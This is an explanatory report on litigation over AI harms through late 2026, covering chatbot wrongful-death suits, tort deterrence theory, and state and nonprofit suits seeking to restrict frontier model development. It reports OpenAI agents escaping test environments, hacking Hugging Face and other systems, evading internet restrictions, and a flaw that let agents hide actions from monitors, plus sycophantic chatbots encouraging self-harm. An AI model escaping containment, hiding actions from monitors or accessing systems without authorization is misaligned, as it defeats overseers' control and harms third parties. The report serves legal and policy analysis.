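The parental controls are the change most plausibly caused by the lawsuits. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued and released them about a month later. But newspapers published the family's story on the day of the filing, and the attorneys general had sent their letter the day before. The effects of the lawsuit and the coverage can't be fully separated, because reporters drew on the conversations described in the family's complaint. A suit can put pressure on a company through such coverage years before a trial.

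Character.AI acted a year after Garcia sued, two weeks after California enacted its laws and one day after the senators announced their bill. In Duffy's report, the company acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology but did not attribute its decision to any lawsuit. Garcia had also campaigned for new laws, so her case may have affected the company partly through the legislature.

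Age prediction software estimates from a user's activity whether they are under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings. OpenAI announced it three weeks after the Raines sued, on the day of the Senate hearing, and introduced it four months later. By then California required companion chatbots to remind known minors to take breaks, which gave companies another reason to identify them.

The suits deserve the least credit for the withdrawal of GPT-4o. OpenAI had tried to replace it before the Raines sued, and brought it back because subscribers missed it. By early 2026 few people still chose it over newer models. OpenAI removed it from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The pending cases probably made OpenAI less willing to keep an old, unusually agreeable model, but the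 company gave up no capability by retiring it. The suits have not visibly slowed the release of OpenAI's later models.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But the company acknowledged in court papers that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing figures published by the news site 404 Media, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

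The company had also stopped developing its own large models and begun adapting other developers' published models. Adams presented this as a way to save money. The company had announced in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, that it would rely more on outside models, so her case cannot have started the change.

The app may well outlast the company. On December 2 a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the brand, the app and the AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs offered $24.7 million in cash, and Disney will pay $20 million for a technology license if a judge approves both sales. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. After secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid,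 families with unresolved claims normally have to share what is left with other unsecured creditors.

### Causation

A plaintiff must show that the company's conduct caused the injury. Suicide usually has several causes, and courts have often treated it as the person's own act, for which others are not legally responsible. OpenAI can point to an existing illness, to warnings the chatbot gave or to a user who got around its safeguards. The plaintiffs have better evidence than those in most injury cases because the conversations were saved, but the transcripts do not show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

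Causation is even harder to prove when a user injures someone else. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker. Courts generally ask whether the company could have foreseen such a crime. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out that AI companies' own public warnings about misuse make it easier to argue that the misuse was foreseeable. They add that some courts have protected manufacturers, including gun makers, from liability even for foreseeable crimes.

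Product liability law in some states also requires a physical injury. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit for this reason. It was brought by gamblers who said that the betting company DraftKings had designed its app to addict them. Mondaq presents the decision as a useful precedent for AI companies. It might help them against users who say a chatbot made them delusional or dependent, but it would not help against a claim over a death.

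### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which defeated the claims in *Force v. Facebook*, covers only content that someone else provided. A chatbot's reply fits that description less easily because the company's own model wrote it. It would be hard for a developer to argue that the model only recombines other people's text when the reply matches none of that text. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* notes that Section 230 has not played a central role in the injury suits against AI companies so far.

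The First Amendment free speech defense is more serious. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive its characters' messages. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. One argument against protection is that a model calculates likely words and does not intend to communicate anything. An argument for protection is that people read the output for information and ideas, as they would a book, and a court that could punish a company for it could also discourage lawful answers on politics or medicine.

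Plaintiffs try to avoid the speech question by suing over design. An age check or a parental alert has little to do with anyone's opinions. The approach is less convincing for sycophancy, because the alleged defect is in the text the chatbot produced. A judge who ordered OpenAI to make its model disagree with users more often would come close to regulating the content of the model's output.

### The social media verdicts

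Suits against social media companies are the closest guide to how a jury might treat a chatbot case, because they also concern the design of a digital product and harm to young people. They are several years ahead of the chatbot suits. Moody's counted more than 2,700 suits alleging that social media and gaming platforms had harmed users' mental health.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay that state $375 million in penalties for misleading the public about children's safety. Meta and Google asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict in her court. She refused on June 9, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw there. She rejected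 the free speech defense on similar grounds. Meta expects an appeals court to reverse her ruling, so the distinction between content and design is not yet secure.

The next Los Angeles case was even less informative than *Garcia*. YouTube settled with the plaintiff in June on confidential terms, according to *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026). Meta settled on October 30 during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

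In August 2026, about a week into a trial brought by four states, Meta agreed to a much larger settlement. It will pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor who may speak directly to the attorneys general. Some terms become stricter, and the payments larger, if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar rules. Spread over ten years, the maximum payment is about 1 percent of Meta's annual revenue.

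The individual plaintiff and the states all won money, but only the states won changes to the product. James Steyer, the head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the damaging evidence at trial and a bill then pending in California. The chatbot companies' changes are best explained in a similar way, by a combination of lawsuits, legislators and publicity.

The sums also give a rough idea of what chatbot makers could owe. If each of the 12 coordinated cases cost OpenAI $6 million, the total would be $72 million, less than 0.01 percent of the company's $852 billion valuation. If 2,700 plaintiffs each won that amount, the total would be $16.2 billion, or about 2 percent. Juries may award more for a death, so the totals could be several times higher. Even then, the number of successful plaintiffs would matter more to OpenAI than the outcome of any one case.

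### Why liability cannot deter the largest harms

In the economic theory of deterrence, a company spends money on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected damages. If courts made it pay for all the harm it caused, it would be in the company's interest to take as much care as society would want. The theory works best when harms are fairly common and the company can afford to pay for them.

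The threat of damages fails as an incentive when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so a $2 billion precaution that removes the danger is well worth it. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, however large the judgment. Its expected payment is 1 percent of that, or $0.5 billion. If it thinks only of money, it will not spend $2 billion to save $0.5 billion.

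Companies also care about their reputations, and their executives presumably do not want to cause a disaster. Those motives are separate from liability, and competition may weaken them. Court delays further reduce deterrence, as does any chance that victims will never discover which model was involved.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes punitive damages for uninsurable risks, meaning those where nobody could collect damages once the harm occurred. Because a court cannot make the company pay after the catastrophe, Weil wants it to pay whenever the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident. The company would pay more than the victim's loss, to reflect the catastrophe it had risked.

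In the example above, liability falls $9.5 billion short of the expected harm. If the same carelessness also has a 50 percent chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $19 billion after that accident would make up the difference. If the chance is 10 percent, the court would have to award $95 billion, which is more than the company could pay. The punitive damages alone would exceed the company's assets whenever the chance was below 19 percent. Weil's method therefore works for dangers that usually cause a smaller accident before a catastrophe, and much less well for those that don't.

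Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance. If the law required $500 billion of coverage, an insurer that estimated the risk at 1 percent would charge at least $5 billion, and a developer that removed the danger could save most of that premium. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that a premium due now might influence a company more reliably than a possible lawsuit years later. But they note that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may refuse to cover a catastrophe whose risk nobody can estimate. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

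Existing law also restricts punitive damages. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislatures could loosen that rule, but not the constitutional limit the Supreme Court set in 2003, under which punitive damages can rarely exceed nine times the victim's loss. An accident that did $100 million in damage could then justify roughly $900 million in punitive damages, a small fraction of the $19 billion.

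A death linked to ChatGPT is also a poor example of the smaller accident Weil has in mind, since a flattering chatbot is not obviously a step toward a trillion-dollar disaster. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a much better example, because a more capable model that escaped in the same way might do far more damage.

### Lawsuits beside regulation

van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one, but they want both. Everyone already has a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, so an injured person can sue a developer before any legislature has passed an AI law. Companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Lawsuits can also encourage a company to do more than regulators require, because courts treat a failure to follow common industry practice as evidence of negligence. Regulation,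 for its part, can require precautions against harms that are too large, too widely spread or too hard to trace for a lawsuit.

Their essay also argues that lawsuits could make AI less safe. A company that studies and records its model's dangers creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so it may prefer not to study them. The suit over the epilepsy patient's death gives this worry some support. IBTimes UK reports that the family's lawyers quote OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. The rules firmly forbade reproducing copyrighted text, but gave lower priority to the guidance against giving regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard the patient needed. If they win on that basis, OpenAI might strengthen its medical rule, or other companies might publish less about theirs. Legislatures could prevent the second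 result by requiring companies to investigate and document risks.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks litigation does more harm than good. In *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, it argues that precedents arrive after the technology has changed, and that companies unsure of their duties will either avoid useful products or design them mainly to prevent lawsuits. Start-ups, unlike large developers, cannot afford this. R Street would rely on disclosure, industry standards and supervised trials of new products, with courts enforcing standards set by others.

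The copyright cases show that R Street's complaint about delay is well founded. Its claim that lawyers and administration consume 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in the tort system is more doubtful. A 2022 study for the US Chamber of Commerce, which also wants fewer lawsuits, put the share at a little under half. Character.AI would have collapsed under its computing costs even without the lawsuits, so its collapse doesn't support R Street's concern about smaller companies.

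R Street accepts that companies should sometimes pay when a defective system causes a tangible injury, and a death is the clearest such case. It therefore disagrees with the families mainly about what counts as a defect. R Street prefers to rely on market discipline, but that depends on customers knowing the risks, and Garcia and the Raines say they learned of the danger only after their sons had died.

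## State attorneys general ask courts to restrict new OpenAI models

A few of the families suing over chatbot deaths have asked for limits on one product or one age group, but state attorneys general have asked for broader restrictions. At least twelve states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, mainly over children's safety and misleading claims about ChatGPT. Florida and Texas also want outside experts to approve OpenAI's new models, and California wants a judge to order safer testing.

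Concern about new models grew after OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Florida's complaint and its later motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on June 1. His office's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims under Florida law, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers although the chatbot had encouraged self-harm and violence, and that the company collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. He asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent orders against the data collection and the safety claims, but not for restrictions on new models.

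In July, OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). She sent it back to the state court in September.

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state judge for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists six requests. The broadest would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. The others would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, limit the collection of younger children's data, and stop OpenAI from overstating ChatGPT's safety, giving the chatbot false human attributes, or letting it prolong conversations.

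Some of Uthmeier's evidence came from OpenAI's leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that he quoted Paul Christiano, a new board member, who saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) reports that Uthmeier described his request as a rare injunction that the defendants had publicly endorsed, and that he invited Altman to join it.

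The remarks are better evidence that advanced AI is dangerous than that OpenAI broke a Florida law. Altman and his colleagues had also called for rules covering every developer, which does not mean they agreed to an order against their own company.

The request also fits poorly with the June complaint, which concerns how OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT. A judge can remedy a misleading advertisement by forbidding it. The complaint's closest link to model development is a claim that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by following its own scientists' advice on testing. That might justify an order to test the next version of ChatGPT more carefully, but hardly a ban on developing any model. The motion still appeared to be pending in early December.

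### Eight states and Texas

On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Their complaints mostly follow Florida's. A passage that Common Dreams quotes from Iowa's complaint repeats part of Florida's almost word for word.

Several of the October complaints also cite events since June. Kansas lists AI agents that went onto the internet without permission and hacked other companies. Nebraska wants to stop OpenAI's "unreasonably dangerous activities" that could harm the economy or compromise computer systems. That wording is broad enough to cover training and testing, but a judge would have to specify which activities are included before OpenAI could comply. OpenAI responded that it had already built parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

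Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton followed on October 23, suing six OpenAI entities and Altman under the state's consumer protection law and a law on children's use of online services. The enforceability of the second law is in dispute. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, Paxton wants to bar minors from ChatGPT and to require a safety review before OpenAI releases any model to Texas users. A court-approved independent evaluator would have to consent to each release.

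Paxton's request is much narrower than Florida's because it applies only to release. OpenAI could train a model, use it internally and sell it in other states while the evaluator reviewed it. The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing, so a review before release would not have prevented it.

### California and Oregon

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its main company in San Francisco on November 16. It was the first state suit specifically about the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

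In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI left safeguards off its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. He also warns that OpenAI is pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models, while it cannot reliably control the models it has.

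OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has cited 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements and accessing other people's systems without authorization. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance. He wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, disgorgement of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. There may be little profit to recover because OpenAI had not yet sold the experimental models.

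Mint describes the injunction as an order to develop and test models safely. OpenAI says it has already made many of the changes such an order might contain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation of test environments and wider monitoring, which the company estimates would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. California could therefore win without forcing OpenAI to redesign its research. But OpenAI could then no longer drop the safeguards when they became expensive, because a judge could hold it in contempt.

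The suit should also produce information. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In discovery, he can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to hand over more.

California also has a financial reason to avoid a shutdown. AI companies brought $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The tobacco settlement gave states a similar financial interest in the companies they had sued.

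Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, filed a $2 billion suit against OpenAI a day after California filed its own, accusing the company of endangering children and lying to parents (Konnath, 2026). West Virginia puts OpenAI's annual revenue at over $25 billion, so Oregon is seeking about one month of revenue.

The penalties in the other states depend on what counts as a violation. If a California court counted each of the 80 losses of control once, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted one misleading statement to each of 10 million Californians, they would owe a total of $50 billion. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. One violation for each of 20,000 children would cost up to $200 million. The method of counting could matter more to OpenAI than the penalty per violation, as with the newspaper articles in the New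 York Times case.

### What makes something a public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as clean air or safe roads. A traditional example is a factory whose fumes drift over a town. The state can ask a court to abate the nuisance, which means ending it or making the person responsible pay to remove the danger. Unlike a negligence suit, a nuisance suit can succeed when the worst harm is threatened but hasn't happened yet, so it is one of the few old legal claims suited to a complaint about dangerous research.

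Courts disagree about whether nuisance law also covers products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, although they had stopped selling it decades earlier. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it ruled that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

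Florida's nuisance claim has the same difficulty as Oklahoma's because it is about a lawful product that people choose to use. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the approach unusual. California's claim is closer to the factory, because OpenAI carried out a risky activity on its own computers and the danger escaped to organizations that had never agreed to take part. A break-in by an AI agent is also hard to defend as free speech, unlike a chatbot's reply to a user.

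Bonta must still show that the interference was unreasonable, which involves weighing the harm against the usefulness of the activity. He argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the risk. OpenAI can answer that developers use testing to find dangerous behavior before release, and that it has since repaired the weaknesses. It can also argue that Hugging Face suffered a private injury, for which Hugging Face could sue. Bonta responds that a future escape could affect almost any computer connected to the internet. The 80 incidents help his case because they make the danger look continuous.

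### Why a state has an easier path to an injunction

A private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different from everyone else's. Most people who fear a future AI accident have no such injury, so their suits would fail. An attorney general sues for the public and doesn't need one.

The state suits also belong in state courts, where the federal test from *Winter* does not apply. Uthmeier argues that Florida's consumer protection statute requires him to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which he can do by showing that he will probably win. If the judge agrees, Florida will not have to prove irreparable harm separately, a requirement that often defeats private plaintiffs.

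California has a similar rule for governments that sue under a law that expressly provides for injunctions. The state's Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that if the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and then the judge compares the actual harms. OpenAI could easily show grave harm from an order to stop training, but it would struggle to do so for an order to monitor its experiments.

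Courts commonly excuse states from posting the security that private plaintiffs normally have to provide. But a state still has to show that it will probably prove a violation of law. Even if Florida showed this for its claims about advertising and children's data, it would not automatically be entitled to a ban on model development. OpenAI could also appeal an order immediately and ask a higher court to suspend it, as Napster did within days.

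### Training outside the state

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and uses data centers in several states. A court with authority over a company can sometimes order it to act outside the court's own state. But under Florida's statute, an injunction is "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that the motion would have force beyond Florida. Uthmeier would have to persuade the judge that developing a model in California, before it has any users in Florida, is part of an unfair practice in Florida.

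The US Constitution also limits a state's power to control business elsewhere, though less tightly than companies have sometimes argued. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The ban applied to sales within California. By the same reasoning, Texas could probably set conditions on the models that OpenAI offers to Texans, but Florida's attempt to control development itself is much more doubtful.

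A rule about sales in Texas could still affect users everywhere. The state has more than 30 million people, and a developer that must pass a review there may find it simplest to wait and release the model everywhere at once. It could instead release the model elsewhere and block Texas users, although some would get around the block.

California is in the best position to govern training, because OpenAI's managers make their decisions there. OpenAI could move its headquarters, but that would be slow and expensive, and some of its staff would not follow. Texas is also physically connected to OpenAI's research through the large data center in Abilene, but Paxton's request concerns the release of models rather than their training.

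### Who would check the models

Florida's and Texas's requests would both require somebody to decide whether a model was safe. Judges can appoint experts for this purpose, and Meta's settlement with the states includes an independent auditor. An auditor can easily check whether an app closes at midnight, but would find it much harder to check whether a model will try to escape from a test environment, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

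Outside evaluators can find real problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A court-appointed evaluator would need the right to verify fixes and enough independence to refuse approval.

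The order would also have to be clear enough for OpenAI to know when it was in breach. Florida wants to require approval for developing "any" model, which could include a tiny research model that poses no danger. Developers train large models in stages and may adjust them many times after release, so the judge would have to say which changes required new approval. An order limited to models above a certain level of ability would be more practical, but the judge would need expert help to choose the level.

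If several states won separate orders, OpenAI might answer to several evaluators with different standards. Florida's evaluator could approve a model that Texas's rejected. OpenAI would then have to satisfy Texas's evaluator or leave the state.

### Federal law and the Trump administration

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. OpenAI's attempt to keep the Florida case in federal court raised the narrower question of whether complete preemption applied. Under that rule, courts treat a state claim as a federal one and hear it in federal court, but only in the few areas where federal law is dominant enough, such as employee pension plans. Cannon ruled that the rule did not apply to Florida's claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida had used a federal children's privacy law to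 help show that OpenAI's practices were unfair, but made no claim under that law.

OpenAI can still argue ordinary preemption in the state court. The argument is more promising against the privacy claims than against the request to restrict model development. Congress has limited what states may add to the federal privacy rules, but it has passed no comprehensive law on how companies train frontier models, so there is little federal law for a state order to contradict.

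The Trump administration opposes extensive state regulation of AI. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the department must find a conflict with a federal statute or the Constitution. Most of the claims against OpenAI also rest on rules about deception, defective products and nuisance that apply to every business. The December order told officials to spare child safety laws when drafting a national framework for Congress.

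Politics may also restrain the administration, since nine of the twelve attorneys general are Republicans. The lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out that the eight states that sued in October did not wait for federal AI rules. Congress could still pass a law expressly blocking such suits, as it did for gun makers.

### Restricting one company

OpenAI says it is being singled out. After California sued, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He had responded to Florida in September by calling for industry-wide policies. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law, by requiring developers to monitor their models during training, according to its policy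 newsletter.

This is a weak legal defense. A driver cannot escape a speeding fine because other drivers were speeding, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Bonta had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

The objection is stronger as a prediction about safety. If a judge stopped only OpenAI, its competitors could keep training, just as they could have if Musk had won his case. The most capable models might then come from a company with weaker safeguards. An order to monitor experiments properly would carry less of this risk because it would delay OpenAI much less. A nonprofit has tried to avoid the problem by suing five developers together.

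Like the chatbot suits, the state suits might discourage companies from documenting dangers, because Bonta relies heavily on what OpenAI published or told his office. A court cannot impose a reporting duty on developers that are not parties to the case.

### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in the summer and fall of 2026. The table lists both interruptions alongside the legal and public pressure on the company.

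| Date in 2026 | Incidents and OpenAI's actions | Legal and public pressure |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | – | Florida sues over ChatGPT |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI halts some research | News coverage begins |
| August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold | Fifteen attorneys general demand a stop to the testing behind the breach |
| Early September | – | California announces an investigation; a researcher resigns from Anthropic in protest |
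| September 20 | An agent gets around internet restrictions; OpenAI stops that run | – |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces a wider pause | – |
| September 28 | – | Florida asks for the injunction |
| About September 30 | – | California serves a subpoena |
| October 1 | Training resumes | – |
| October 14 | – | Eight states sue |
| October 23 | OpenAI announces that training has resumed | Texas sues |

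The first interruption affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI attributed the interruption to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It said the new security work had been very costly and had delayed its research.

In the second case, the agent was supposed to have no access to the live internet but sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defenses further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

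OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company said it fixed. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began by OpenAI's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not learn of the restart for another three weeks, so the eight states may have believed training was still on hold when they sued.

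OpenAI announced its pause three days before Florida filed its motion, so the motion cannot have caused the pause unless the company had advance warning, and there is no public evidence that it did. But OpenAI was already under other legal pressure. The letter from 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Seven of the 15 states had sued or would sue by the end of October. If OpenAI had carried on after another escape, it would also have given those states strong evidence of recklessness.

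OpenAI also faced strong public pressure that month. Altman had just told the UN Security Council that the company should not train models it might be unable to control, so continuing as normal after an agent had evaded its restrictions would have been embarrassing regardless of the legal risk.

The incident itself still best explains the pause. OpenAI stopped the affected run before Florida filed its motion, the conditions for resuming addressed the failure, and the company had reacted similarly in July, before the 15 states wrote to it. The timing of the restart also suggests that legal exposure was not the main cause. OpenAI resumed three days after Florida's motion and about a day after California's subpoena, as dated in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A company acting mainly out of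 fear of the courts would probably have waited for a hearing. Lawsuits and public criticism may have encouraged OpenAI to extend the pause from one run to all its most capable models, and to announce it, but most of the evidence for its motives comes from OpenAI itself.

No court ordered either interruption. Together they slowed some of OpenAI's work for weeks and ended the training of one model, but OpenAI has not published enough to show how much they delayed its next releases. The September pause also helped OpenAI answer Florida, because Pusateri could say that the company had already stopped voluntarily. Judges are usually wary of that argument because a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again, as OpenAI did that same week.

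## The nonprofit lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued five developers in San Francisco Superior Court to freeze frontier AI development. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and the defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceX Super Intelligence. Naming all five avoids OpenAI's objection that the state suits single it out, but private groups lack several of an attorney general's legal advantages. No ruling had been reported by early December, so the suit had not yet changed any of the five outcomes.

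### One claim, two orders

According to Nagle in *Just the Docs*, the complaint makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The UCL does not list forbidden practices, so a plaintiff can point to a breach of another law or argue that a practice offends a policy the state has already adopted. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the groups rely on three such policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorized access. They also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. That law matters because, in the incidents they describe, no employee told the AI agents to break into anything.

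The groups want two court orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model. The other would bar AI systems from autonomously directing AI research. Legal Reader describes the second order as a ban on programs built to improve continuously without human oversight. The companies could keep selling the models they already have. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages or penalties under the UCL, so the case is almost entirely about these orders.

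The complaint argues that the danger is already present, citing AI agents that allegedly escaped test environments and reached a government health database and state vote-count data. The groups' press release, which the Orlando Advocate published, adds that an agent submitted a false police report.

Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In an August post that Athrappully quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had predicted that AI would bring people more prosperity, health and freedom, as earlier technologies had.

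### What the executives' warnings prove

Much of the complaint draws on statements by the defendants' own leaders. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go disastrously. It also cites a Securities and Exchange Commission filing, made two days before the suit, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

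California's rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a party's own statements against it, so the groups should have little trouble putting these statements before a judge. They show that the companies knew about the danger, but they are much weaker evidence that the next model will cause a disaster. Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI, including models that other companies build, and a prospectus lists remote risks because investors can sue if the company omits one. Even Tamlyn Hunt, who sued OpenAI over the same dangers, conceded in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking in 2015.

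Later statements may help the groups more. In October 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all voiced support for an industrywide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. That support would make it awkward for them to tell a judge that a slowdown would ruin them, though they could still object that they did not mean an indefinite order from one court.

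### Earlier requests for a pause

Plaintiffs had asked for something similar before. In 2023 the Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action that asked a court to freeze the development of OpenAI's products and commercial access to them until the company set up an independent council to approve uses, Courthouse News reported. In February 2024 a Florida woman sued to pause development by OpenAI and others, according to the Daily Dot's *OpenAI sued for facilitating the eventual creation of autonomous, evil, murder bots*. Both suits combined claims about the danger of advanced AI with complaints about personal data.

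Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, had spent two years trying to get AI legislation through the state legislature. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself, and asked the judge to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures. He described this as a pause. Many of the measures were ones OpenAI had once promised, such as spending 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research.

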